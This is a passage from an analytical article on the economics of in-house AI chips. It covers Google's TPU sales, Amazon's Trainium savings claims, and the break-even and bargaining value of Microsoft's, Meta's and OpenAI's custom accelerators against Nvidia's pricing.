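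Google earns more per hour from renting out a TPU than from selling it. In the estimates above, an outside sale brings Google 18 cents for each hour the chip runs, while renting to Anthropic at $1.60 brings between 32 and 57 cents. When it rents out the chip, Google has to supply the building, the electricity and the staff.

### Why Google sells to its rivals

Anthropic's Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, and cheaper computing, an advantage Google could have kept to itself, helps Anthropic lower its prices or train larger models.

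One reason to sell is that Google can't install TPUs as fast as it would like. Patel and colleagues consider power its main bottleneck and say that signing a contract with a new data center operator can take up to three years. A TPU in someone else's building uses none of Google's power, so Google gives up little by selling it as long as there are enough chips. If chips are the bottleneck, each sale also has an opportunity cost, because Gemini or Google's cloud could have used the chip. In September, an analyst asked Broadcom why Google wasn't ordering more when it says it is short of supply, and Tan answered by talking about financing for Anthropic and OpenAI.

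Refusing to sell also wouldn't stop Anthropic from getting computing power. Anthropic already uses Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so Google would lose the revenue and gain only a little protection for Gemini. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it shares in Anthropic's success whether or not it sells to the company. According to Patel and colleagues, Google agreed to hold no more than 15% and to give up voting rights.

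Larger volumes also spread the design cost over more chips. Google doesn't publish what it spends on designing TPUs. If it spent $2 billion a year and made two million chips a year, the design cost would be $1,000 per chip, or about 3 cents an hour over four years. At only 100,000 chips a year, it would be $20,000 per chip, or 57 cents an hour, slightly more than the 54 cents saved by paying Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's. Google is large enough to justify its own chip without outside sales, but those sales still lower the cost of each chip.

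Outside customers improve the software too. For years Google built its TPU tools for its own engineers, and few developers elsewhere learned to use them. Meta rented TPUs between 2020 and 2023, then cancelled because PyTorch, the programming framework its researchers use, ran poorly on them. Google is now rebuilding PyTorch support for TPUs as TorchTPU, with help from the companies that maintain the most popular open inference software. Google can offer smaller discounts to customers who no longer have to rewrite their code for TPUs.

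Google also buys GPUs for its cloud, so it benefits if competition makes them cheaper. OpenAI reportedly got about 30% off its Nvidia hardware without using any TPUs, according to The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%*.

### What Nvidia could do about it

As a chip vendor, Google has to price against Nvidia, and Nvidia has much more margin to give up. The benchmark makes it possible to estimate how far the B200's price would have to fall from $35,000 to match Ironwood's external cost per token, assuming a four-year life and no interest:

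| Setting | Price at which the B200 matches Ironwood | Nvidia's gross margin at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second per user | $14,700 | 56% |
| 100 tokens a second per user | $23,800 | 73% |
| Half of all answers finished within 20 seconds | $30,400 | 79% |

Nvidia could match Ironwood in the last two settings and still earn about the same percentage margin on the chip as it does across the company. It has little reason to do so while it can sell everything it makes at full price.

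Better chips from Nvidia would have the same effect as a price cut. The Decoder reports that in late 2025 SemiAnalysis saw a scenario in which Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems would become cheaper to use than the eighth-generation TPU, even for Google's own work. Tan says that the 8i performs as well as Vera Rubin or better, but his company, Broadcom, sells the 8i, and Ibarra and colleagues have yet to benchmark it. Google can lower its outside price by about 15% before it reaches its own cost. If Vera Rubin's advantage were larger than that, outside customers would have to accept a worse deal than Nvidia's or leave, and Google would be better off buying GPUs for some of its own work.

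## Amazon's Trainium: savings claimed and prices charged

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, designs the Trainium accelerators. Amazon has so far only rented them out, through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most of the public information about the savings comes from Amazon. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs. Trainium3, which began shipping at the start of 2026, has 30% to 40% better price-performance than Trainium2.

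Jassy also expects Trainium, at scale, to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He expects the operating margin to be "several hundred basis points" (several percentage points) higher than if Amazon relied on other companies' chips for inference.

### What the customer saves

Price-performance is the amount of work a customer gets per dollar of rent, so a 30% improvement makes the same work 23% cheaper, not 30%. A job that costs $100 on GPUs costs $100 / 1.3, or $77, on Trainium2.

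Together, the two claims imply that Trainium3 does 1.69 to 1.82 times as much work per dollar as the GPUs in the first comparison, which would make the same job 41% to 45% cheaper. But those GPUs competed with Trainium2, and Nvidia has released better ones since. If a newer GPU did 40% more work per dollar than the old ones, Trainium3 would do only 21% to 30% more work per dollar than the newer GPU. Jassy didn't name the GPUs, the workloads or the rental rates behind either figure.

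Amazon said on its earnings call that customers saved more than $2 billion in the quarter to September 2026 by using Trainium or Graviton, its general-purpose processor, 华尔街见闻 reported. Amazon's chip business brings in more than $25 billion a year, or about $6.3 billion a quarter. If each of those dollars buys 30% more work than the alternative, customers would have paid about $1.9 billion more elsewhere for the same work. The $2 billion may therefore be the price-performance claim restated in dollars rather than separate evidence for it.

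Such savings also depend on GPU prices at the time. If GPU rents rise by 15% while Trainium2 rents stay the same, the 30% advantage becomes 50%.

### What Amazon keeps

Amazon can earn a higher percentage margin on Trainium than on GPUs and still pass the whole saving on to customers. Suppose a unit of work on GPUs rents for $100 and costs Amazon $65, a margin of 35%. On Trainium2 the same work rents for $77. If Amazon's margin there is four points higher, at 39%, its cost is $47 and its profit is $30. The cost has fallen by $18 and the price by $23, so the customer gets more than the whole saving and Amazon earns $5 less per unit of work.

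Amazon could still prefer this outcome, because it earns 64 cents of profit on each dollar of cost instead of 54. To earn the original $35 per unit, it would need a margin of 45.5%, which is 10.5 points above its GPU margin. The required increase equals the price-performance gain multiplied by the GPU margin, so a cloud that earns little on GPUs needs a smaller one. At the 14% margin that Oracle reportedly earned, the increase would be 4.2 points, which is about "several hundred basis points".

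Jassy's two claims about Amazon's own savings can be combined in the same way. Chips and servers last Amazon five to six years, so once it has saved $20 billion of capital spending every year for that long, its yearly depreciation is also $20 billion lower. Let S be that yearly saving, R the yearly revenue of AWS, m its operating margin and Δ the part of the margin that comes from Trainium. If customers buy the same amount of computing either way, the total price cut they receive is:

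D = (S − Δ × R) / (1 − m + Δ)

AWS had sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion in the September quarter (Amazon, 2026), which is an operating margin m of 38.7% and annualized revenue of $184 billion. Jassy expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% in each year would raise annual revenue to about $361 billion. The table shows the share of a $20 billion saving that would go to customers.

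| AWS revenue per year | Trainium adds 3 points of margin | Trainium adds 5 points of margin |
|---|---|---|
| $184 billion | 113% | 81% |
| $361 billion | 71% | 15% |

Jassy's statements are therefore compatible with customers getting all of the saving or very little of it. The calculation also applies the margin claim to all AWS revenue, though Jassy made it only about inference. If he meant several hundred basis points of inference revenue, the amount is much smaller. AWS's AI business passed $25 billion a year in the June quarter, and Jassy says inference is "well over" half of AI revenue. Three to five points on half of $25 billion is $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion a year, compared with $5.5 billion to $9.2 billion on all of AWS.

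Calculating exactly how Amazon and its customers split the savings from Trainium would require knowing, per unit of work, the average rent after discounts and Amazon's cost for both Trainium and GPUs. Amazon publishes neither cost, keeps its negotiated rents private and doesn't report Trainium's revenue separately from that of its other chips.

Some of the saving may never appear in rental rates. According to the shareholder letter, Bedrock, the AWS service that sells the output of many companies' models, runs most of its inference on Trainium. Bedrock customers pay by the token, whichever chip is used, so a cheaper chip benefits them only if Amazon lowers the token price. This makes Bedrock the service where Amazon could most easily keep the saving.

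AWS's operating margin rose several hundred basis points in the year to September 2026, from about 34.5% to 38.7%, but the shortage of computing could also have caused this rise. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, quotes Jassy as saying that a cloud provider that gets capacity from neoclouds has an operating margin about 3,500 basis points lower than one with long leases on its data centers. By Jassy's figures, how a cloud obtains its capacity affects its margin far more than whose chips it uses.

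### $20 billion or $50 billion

Jassy wrote in April that Amazon's chip business had an annual revenue run rate of more than $20 billion. If the business were a separate company that sold this year's chips to AWS and others, the figure would be about $50 billion. The $30 billion gap mostly reflects when the revenue is counted, rather than the margin that Amazon avoids paying Nvidia.

Suppose a company makes 100,000 chips and rents each one out for $8,000 a year. It reports $0.8 billion of revenue in the first year. If it had sold them for $20,000 each, it would have reported $2 billion, which is 2.5 times as much, the same as the ratio of $50 billion to $20 billion. The cost of making the chips doesn't affect this ratio, so it would be the same at any markup. Over five years, the rentals bring in $4 billion, but the company also has to provide power, buildings and staff.

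Both totals also include products that don't compete with Nvidia's GPUs. Graviton replaces ordinary processors from Intel and AMD, and Nitro is a card that handles networking and security in AWS servers. The avoided margin would be what Amazon would have paid for GPUs to do Trainium's work, minus what the Trainium chips cost it.

In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Amazon reported a combined run rate of more than $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton. The $20 billion figure in April also included Nitro, so part of the apparent doubling may come from the change in definition. By July the total had passed $25 billion, according to Amazon.

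### The price of a Trainium hour

The figures for Amazon's GPUs and for Trainium measure different things. The $5.97 an hour that Amazon charged for a prepaid H100 in October 2026 is a price, while outside estimates for Trainium3 concern its cost. Jassy's 30% can be used to work out what a Trainium2 would have to rent for, if the H100 is the comparable GPU:

Trainium2 rate = H100 rate × work done relative to an H100 / 1.3

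| Work per hour, relative to an H100 | Implied rate with the H100 at $5.19 (August) | Implied rate with the H100 at $5.97 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $2.30 |
| 75% | $2.99 | $3.44 |
| 100% | $3.99 | $4.59 |

These are the rates at which Jassy's claim would be true, not Amazon's list prices. Jassy made the claim months before the H100 rate went up.

Which chip is cheaper for its performance depends on the rating used to compare them, and the best rating to use depends on the customer's model. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said in a keynote reproduced by Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, that the next chip, Trainium4, will have ten times Trainium3's computing speed with four-bit numbers, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory. If it rented for three times as much as Trainium3, it would be 70% cheaper per unit of computing speed, 40% cheaper per unit of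 bandwidth and 50% more expensive per gigabyte of memory.

Trainium3 appears to cost 53% to 62% less per chip than Nvidia's GB200. SemiAnalysis puts it at $20,000 to $25,000, compared with about $53,000 for a GB200, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). It isn't clear whether the Trainium3 figure is what Amazon pays or what it would charge, which would include Amazon's margin.

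### Are Amazon's GPU prices a way to sell Trainium?

Under the Edgeworth-Salinger effect, a cloud that earns more on its own chip has a reason to raise the price of its GPUs. Amazon's H100 price increase between August and October 2026 fits this theory, but a shortage could also explain it.

Scarcity is the better explanation for 2026, because Amazon had few Trainium chips for customers who gave up GPUs. Trainium2 had largely sold out by April, and Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed. In October, Jassy said that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. Amazon would gain nothing by raising GPU prices to steer customers toward a sold-out chip. Rents also rose steeply at clouds that have no chip of their own.

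Amazon's purchases don't suggest that it is trying to shrink its GPU business either. Jassy said it installs an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year. If Amazon keeps that pace and installs its planned 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs evenly over two years, they will make up about 44% of the accelerators it installs over that period. Amazon might have ordered more GPUs without Trainium, so this is weaker evidence than the sold-out chips.

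Amazon's incentive to steer customers toward Trainium could take effect once the chip is no longer scarce. Luco and Marshall's method for soft drinks could then be used to compare changes in Amazon's GPU rents with changes at Oracle or CoreWeave, which have no chip to steer customers toward. Without data on negotiated discounts, though, the comparison would cover only the small customers who pay list prices.

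### Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments

Two AI labs account for much of the demand for Trainium. Amazon (2026) announced in its March-quarter results that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, and that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts from 2027. *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. OpenAI also committed more than $100 billion. *Amazon's chip business could be worth $50 billion, Jassy says* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's deal expanded a seven-year, $38 billion agreement from November 2025.

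Amazon reported more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium in April, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The two labs would account for almost 90% of that if they spent all of their pledged money on Trainium, but their real share is probably lower because both can spend some of it on other AWS services.

The price per chip-hour can't be found by dividing the $100 billion by the five gigawatts of capacity. If a Trainium chip drew as much power as a B200 in Matsuoka's model, five gigawatts would run about 3.8 million chips. Over ten years of constant use, $100 billion would come to 30 cents per chip-hour. Power and operations alone cost 35 cents per chip-hour in that model, so Amazon can't have agreed to that rate. More likely, the capacity will arrive gradually and the $100 billion is a minimum.

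Amazon also owns part of both companies. If a cloud provider owns 10% of a lab and gives it a $1 billion discount, its stake in the lab gains about $100 million in value, as long as the lab keeps the saving as profit. In Amazon's accounts, the discount lowers AWS's operating income, while gains on the shares appear outside operating income. In the September quarter of 2025, Amazon booked pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments, compared with AWS operating income of $11.4 billion. Amazon may therefore offer a lab a low Trainium price partly as an investment, and that price would be a poor guide to what other customers could get.

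### What the tests found

SemiAnalysis has published two tests of Trainium3 since October. The first covered training. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes this as Trainium's historical weakness because researchers change their models so often. The firm's engineers used Trainium3 machines for a couple of weeks and liked the experience, but they ran into some bugs and found the software far less mature than CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI code relies on.

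The second test measured inference. The benchmark, AgentX, replays real sessions of AI coding agents. Its first set came from 393 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, and the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*). *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium3 did more work per dollar of total cost than every accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin at every response speed tested, but was slower to produce the first word of an answer.

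Faisal reports that Amazon submitted this result, and Chen and colleagues thank Amazon's chip designers for helping to validate their experiments. Vendors often tune their own entries in such benchmarks, as Google's engineers did for Ironwood, so the result probably shows what an expert customer can achieve. It covers only one model, GLM (versions 5.2 and 5.3), with numbers stored in four bits.

Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). The comparison assumed a total cost of $1.05 per Trainium3 chip, presumably per hour. If the 4% in the title is the lead in work per chip at the same setting, the GB300's implied cost is:

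$1.05 × 2.28 / 1.04 = $2.30 an hour

That is close to the $2.26 for a B300 implied by SemiAnalysis's TPU benchmark, which supports this reading. Trainium3's advantage would then come almost entirely from its low cost rather than its speed. But customers pay the rent Amazon charges, not what the chip costs Amazon. If Amazon charged the same for both chips, customers would get 4% more work per dollar from Trainium3, and Amazon would keep the remaining $1.25 an hour.

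Vera Rubin threatens that advantage. Amazon began renting it out on December 1, 2026, and says it is 2.5 times as fast at inference as the GB300. Amazon doesn't expect Trainium4 systems to enter production until the second half of 2027, so Trainium3 will compete with Vera Rubin for at least six months.

Customers also have to pay to move their software. The AI infrastructure startup Reactor began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from Amazon employees and AI agents. TechSpot reports that Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware. If such a move costs $1 million and saves 23%, a company that spends $10 million a year on GPUs recovers the money in about five months, while one that spends $500,000 a year needs almost nine years. This helps explain why the largest commitments come from two labs that have enough engineers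 to do the work.

Amazon is trying to make it easier for customers to move to Trainium. It has released TorchNeuron, open-source software that lets developers run existing PyTorch code on the chips. As with Google's TorchTPU, easier switching would let Amazon offer smaller discounts, at least until rival chips become as easy to adopt.

### Selling Trainium outside Amazon

Amazon's plans to sell the chips became firmer over the year. In his April letter, Jassy called it "quite possible" that Amazon would sell racks of chips to other companies. In July he saw a "real chance" of selling Trainium outside AWS (Chen 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). On October 29 he announced that sales would start in late 2027.

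Amazon hasn't named a buyer, price or volume for Trainium sales. TechSpot reports that the first products will be ready-to-use systems, and that engineers are testing Trainium with different networking equipment and in data centers AWS didn't build. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, SemiAnalysis's Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) expect Amazon to sell Trainium3 and think competitors' huge markups give it a good opening.

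Jassy said on the October call that selling a chip brings Amazon cash immediately, while renting it out earns more revenue and free cash flow over five or six years. The immediate cash matters because Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion in the year to September, and it plans to spend about $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and more in 2027.

TSMC's limited capacity works against selling Trainium chips to outside customers. Jassy said every chip designer gets an allocation, and Ehsan points out that AWS can't rent out a chip it has sold, while it has a $578 billion backlog of orders. The sale price has to at least cover that lost rent, less the costs the buyer would take on. Amazon will review the balance between selling and renting about once a year.

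If a Trainium3 costs Amazon $22,500, the middle of SemiAnalysis's estimate, a 30% gross margin like the one estimated for Google's TPU systems would give a price of about $32,100, 39% below the GB200's $53,000. Buyers would save about two thirds of the difference between Amazon's cost and Nvidia's price, but they would have to build and run the data centers themselves.

How Amazon organizes its chip unit, Annapurna, could also affect the price. According to Xie and colleagues, Annapurna has been separate from AWS, with its own profit and loss account, since a reorganization in December 2025. If Annapurna charged AWS a markup and AWS added its own margin on top, Amazon would recreate internally the double margin that designing its own chip can remove. Jassy oversees both businesses and can prevent this by telling AWS to base its prices on the chip's true cost.

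## Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI: designing a chip or threatening to buy one

Google and Amazon have run their own accelerators for years and now rent them out or sell them. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are at an earlier stage. They use their chips mainly for their own products and still depend on chips from Nvidia and AMD. Designing a chip can therefore save them money by replacing GPUs or by helping them negotiate lower GPU prices with Nvidia.

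### How many chips a design needs

A company that designs a chip pays a one-off design cost D and then a unit cost c for every chip it orders. Suppose a vendor charges V for its chip, and the company's chip does a share r of that chip's work. If the company makes N chips, they replace r × N of the vendor's. It breaks even when both routes cost the same:

D + c × N = V × r × N

Solving for N gives the number of chips it has to make:

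N = D / (V × r − c)

If V × r is below c, the company loses money on every chip, and higher volume only adds to the loss.

Matsuoka estimates the costs for an accelerator comparable to Nvidia's Rubin. A vendor would charge $58,000 to $78,000, and a company's own chip would cost $42,000 to $50,000, including a share of the design cost. The midpoints are $68,000 and $46,000. Matsuoka puts the design cost only at several hundred million dollars over 100,000 chips, so the $500 million used here is an assumption. It comes to $5,000 per chip, which leaves a unit cost of $41,000. With equal performance, the break-even is:

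$500 million ÷ ($68,000 − $41,000) = about 18,500 chips

If the company's chip does 80% of the work of the vendor's chip, it replaces only $54,400 worth of the vendor's product, and the break-even volume doubles to about 37,300 chips. If it does 60%, the project never breaks even.

A company's first chip could easily be 20% slower than an established vendor's. Matsuoka expects a first chip to use 45% to 55% of its memory bandwidth, compared with 60% for established vendors' chips. With equally fast memory, it would reach 75% to 92% of the vendor's performance.

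| Assumptions | Break-even at equal performance | Break-even at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoints, $500 million design cost | 18,500 | 37,300 |
| Vendor price $78,000, unit cost $37,000 | 12,200 | 19,700 |
| Vendor price $58,000, unit cost $45,000 | 38,500 | 357,000 |
| Midpoints, $2 billion design cost | 74,100 | 149,300 |
| Midpoints, vendor cuts its price by 30% | 75,800 | never |

The formula counts only the chips, but slower chips also need more servers, floor space, power and staff to do the same work. In Matsuoka's model, a Rubin-class chip comes with $34,000 of other equipment and costs about $15,300 to power and operate over four years. Including these costs raises the break-even at 80% performance from 37,300 chips to about 141,000, and below 77% the project never breaks even. At equal performance the break-even doesn't change, because both routes need the same machines.

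The $41,000 is well above the $19,000 or so that Nvidia would spend to make a $68,000 product at a gross margin of 72%. If the production cost were the same, the difference would leave a design partner a margin of 54%, not far from the 60% or so estimated for Broadcom.

### Memory and the odds for a newcomer

Matsuoka argues that designing a chip removes the vendor's margin but not the high price of memory, because the same three companies sell memory to everyone. A small buyer typically pays more for memory than Nvidia does and gets it later. Matsuoka estimates that a newcomer could achieve an advantage of at most 25% to 30% over buying new GPUs.

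Moving a petabyte of data out of memory would more likely cost about 7.2 cents on a well-executed chip and 8.2 cents on an average one, roughly what it costs on a vendor's chip. A late chip or one with poor software would cost 10.5 cents or more. Machines that are already paid off can do the same work for 2.2 to 3.7 cents.

Matsuoka then considers a newcomer that designs a chip and builds a new data center for it. He gives it a 25% chance of success, a 34% chance of a mediocre result and a 41% chance of a loss. Success means that the project returns more than its cost of capital and that computing costs at least 15% less than on new vendor chips. In the mediocre case, the company survives but saves little, and the chip is useful mainly for bargaining and security of supply.

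Matsuoka assigned these probabilities by judgment, not from the cost model. He gives ranges of 15% to 30% for success, 25% to 40% for mediocrity and 35% to 55% for loss. The estimates depend heavily on demand, with a 65% chance of success if AI use keeps growing very fast and 2% if the market crashes.

Microsoft and Meta have better odds than this newcomer because they already run AI services large enough to keep the chips busy. Matsuoka lists three ways to improve the odds: guaranteed internal demand, a secure memory supply and deployment in 2027. Matsuoka estimates that a company with all three would have a 45% to 50% chance of success.

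### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft presented its first accelerator, Maia 100, at a chip conference in 2024 and launched Maia 200, an inference chip, in January 2026. The first machines with the newer chip went into a data center near Des Moines, Iowa. Microsoft's *Maia 200* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 among the models the chip would run for services such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Microsoft claimed 30% better performance per dollar for Maia 200, which would make the same work 23% cheaper. According to TechInformed, the comparison is with the newest hardware in Microsoft's own fleet. At the launch, according to heise's *Microsoft Azure*, Microsoft hadn't announced a price for renting the chip. The claim is therefore probably about Microsoft's costs, and Copilot subscribers would benefit only if Microsoft lowered the subscription price.

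Microsoft described its third-generation chip, the Maia 300, on October 12, 2026, in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026). IEEE ComSoc had expected the chip in September. Microsoft plans to start deploying it in 2027 and to install several gigawatts, making Maia the main inference system for its own products.

That is far more than it needs to break even. A rack of 96 chips draws up to 167 kilowatts (Peddie, 2026, *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*), so one gigawatt would power about 575,000 chips, before counting cooling and other building overheads. The break-even of 18,500 chips would need only 32 megawatts, and the largest break-even in the table, 357,000 chips, would need about 620 megawatts.

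Microsoft's efficiency claims are harder to assess. Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026) quotes a report that Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as GPU-based systems in Microsoft's own applications. Microsoft also says Maia 300 does more than 2.5 times as much work per watt as Maia 200. Together, those figures would make Maia 300 more than four times as efficient as GPUs, but Microsoft claims only 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". Unless the workloads differ, the GPUs in the newer comparison must be about three times as efficient as those in the older one. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned the 40% figure.

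Peddie notes that Microsoft hasn't disclosed what share of its AI work Maia will do. Microsoft also hasn't named any outside customers for the chips, though IEEE ComSoc reported that Anthropic was in talks to rent them. *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (Shrout, 2026), a sponsored analysis, says Microsoft will keep using Nvidia and AMD accelerators alongside Maia. Nvidia reports its sales to hyperscalers only as a group, so its figures don't show how much Microsoft or Meta buys. But server builders warned Microsoft, among other companies, of price increases of more than 15% on Nvidia systems, so Microsoft remains exposed to Nvidia's prices.

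### Meta's MTIA

Meta announced four chips in March 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc. The MTIA 300, which entered production in mid-2026, trains the models that rank posts and recommend content. The MTIA 400 handles both that work and generative AI, and the 450 and 500 run trained models to generate text and images. Meta plans a new generation about every six months and expects to deploy the 500 in large numbers in late 2027.

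Design cost matters more when Meta produces four designs in such a short time. If each cost $500 million and shared nothing with the others, Meta would need about 74,100 chips, at equal performance, to recover the $2 billion. In practice the designs probably share many circuits and much of their software. Matsuoka reports that Meta expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and $2 billion is less than 2% of that.

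Meta could also gain more from a specialized chip than the formula's examples assume. Its ranking models run at very large scale and differ from the language models that most GPU buyers run. If a chip built for them did 20% more work than the vendor's, the break-even at Matsuoka's midpoints would drop from 18,500 chips to about 12,300. But Meta's models could change before the chip is ready.

Meta says it wants to lower infrastructure costs and add suppliers, but IEEE ComSoc gives no figure for the savings. Meta is also buying a gigawatt of AMD's MI450 accelerators, with deployment in the second half of 2026, so it still needs outside vendors even though it designs its own chips.

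IEEE ComSoc wrote in September that Microsoft's and Meta's chips had reached volume production, but a month earlier Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, wrote that neither program had got off the ground despite years of work. Both may be fair, since a chip can be in production and still do only a small part of its owner's AI work. Shan and colleagues take the slow start as evidence that cost alone doesn't decide whether a chip succeeds.

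### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI started later than Microsoft and Meta but moved quickly. It began building a chip team in mid-2024 and announced a partnership with Broadcom in October 2025 for 10 gigawatts of accelerators. By November 2025 it had sent the finished design to the foundry. OpenAI unveiled the chip, called Jalapeño, in June 2026 and said the design took nine months, with help from its own AI models (OpenAI, 2026). Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the start of hiring.

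Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design of its Jalapeño chip, and that Broadcom contributed expertise in areas such as connections between chips. OpenAI still pays Broadcom a margin, which Shan and colleagues describe as high but lower than Nvidia's. Ehsan's *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung. A second partner could help OpenAI negotiate with Broadcom, much as having MediaTek as a partner helps Google.

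In tests in August 2026, Jalapeño and Nvidia's Vera Rubin produced almost the same number of output tokens per dollar of total cost. With equal output per dollar, OpenAI would save nothing by replacing Vera Rubin systems with Jalapeño and could not recover the cost of designing it. However, only the Vera Rubin tests used speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks the guesses. Shan and colleagues say the technique typically cuts the cost per token to between a third and a fifth of what it was, so Jalapeño could produce far more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin once OpenAI adds it.

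The tests also favored Jalapeño in some ways. OpenAI supplied the results, though Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory. The prompts were 8,000 tokens long and the answers 1,000, which is easier to tune for than the long sessions of coding agents. Nvidia was already shipping Vera Rubin to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

OpenAI plans to start deploying its chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually through 2027, with most of that year's output coming near the end of the year. The chip can therefore do little to reduce OpenAI's need for GPUs before 2028. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model was still running on Nvidia hardware.

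The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports that OpenAI may put about 300 megawatts of its Jalapeño chips in a data center it would lease. Each chip draws 700 watts. If the rest of the machine and the cooling doubled that to 1,400 watts per chip, the site would hold about 214,000 chips, more than every break-even point in the table except the worst case.

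Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. If Microsoft rents them back to OpenAI, OpenAI will avoid Nvidia's margin but still pay Microsoft's. For now, OpenAI doesn't plan to sell the chip more widely. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that the company expects its own needs to keep it busy for a long time.

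### What a threat to switch is worth

A company that can make its own chip has no reason to pay a vendor more than the alternative would cost. In the same symbols, the highest price it should accept is:

highest price = (c + D / N) / r

For a company that would make 100,000 chips with the same performance as the vendor's, Matsuoka's midpoints give a price limit of $46,000, which is 32% below the vendor's $68,000. If the company's chip has 80% of the performance, the limit is $57,500, or 15% below. Once the company has paid for the design, D no longer affects the decision. The limits then fall to $41,000 and $51,250, so a finished chip is a stronger threat than a planned one.

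Designing a chip can pay for itself even if the company makes few of them, because the threat of switching can win a discount from the GPU vendor. A company that buys 200,000 GPUs at $68,000 each spends $13.6 billion, so a 3.7% discount covers the cost of a $500 million design. But the company has to convince the vendor that it would switch, which is hard to do with a chip that is late or slow.

Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet before deploying a single TPU. The Decoder attributes this discount to OpenAI's credible threat to switch to TPUs or other alternatives. A discount of that size is plausible because it is close to the 32% limit calculated above and would still leave Nvidia with a large profit. A chip that costs Nvidia $19,000 to make would have a 60% gross margin at a price of $47,600.

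It is less clear that TPUs were responsible. By late 2025 OpenAI also had its own chip design and a large agreement with AMD, and any of these could have strengthened its position. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes at full price, it can also sell a departing customer's share to someone else. It would then give a discount mainly to protect its long-term position, for example because a lab that moves its software to another chip may not come back.

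### Shares instead of a lower price

Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia invests in the leading labs to keep their business without cutting prices. This reasoning depends on how far a price cut would spread. If Nvidia gave 30% off to a customer that accounts for a tenth of its sales, its overall gross margin would fall only from 75% to about 74%. If every customer got the same discount, it would fall to 64%. An investment in one lab doesn't set a lower price that other buyers can ask for.

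As with Nvidia's investments in neoclouds, though, a share purchase is a discount only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares. Nvidia's hardware for one gigawatt of computing costs roughly $40 billion, if the Bernstein figure for Broadcom's competitor applies to Nvidia. If Nvidia buys $12 billion of a lab's shares for each gigawatt the lab orders, the lab needs only $28 billion from other sources, or 30% less. But if the shares are worth $12 billion, the lab's existing owners have given up that much of the company, and the hardware still costs $40 billion.

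Patel and colleagues present the 30% saving as part of this argument about equity, which suggests it may include investment as well as lower prices. If so, much of it could be financing. Whether the saving comes from investment or lower prices matters less to a lab that is short of cash than to its shareholders.

Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI was a letter of intent, and Matsuoka reports that it stalled in February 2026. OpenAI's $90 billion agreement with AMD includes warrants, which give OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares on set terms. The warrants are closer to a real discount than Nvidia's planned investment, because OpenAI can gain a stake in its vendor instead of selling a stake in itself.

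Nvidia disputes the idea that it needs to buy its customers' loyalty. Patel and colleagues say the company responded to the TPU's success by publicly stating that it was well ahead of its competitors. A stake in a lab does little to make up for lost sales. If Nvidia owned 5% of a lab that replaced $10 billion of GPUs with its own chips and saved $3 billion, Nvidia's share of the saving would be $150 million, but it would lose more than $7 billion of gross profit.

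### Performance per watt

Nvidia's main argument against cheaper chips is that many data centers can't get more electricity. Shan and colleagues quote chief executive Jensen Huang as saying in 2026 that with one gigawatt of power, "throughput per watt is revenue". Huang sees no sense in choosing the wrong design just because the chips cost less.

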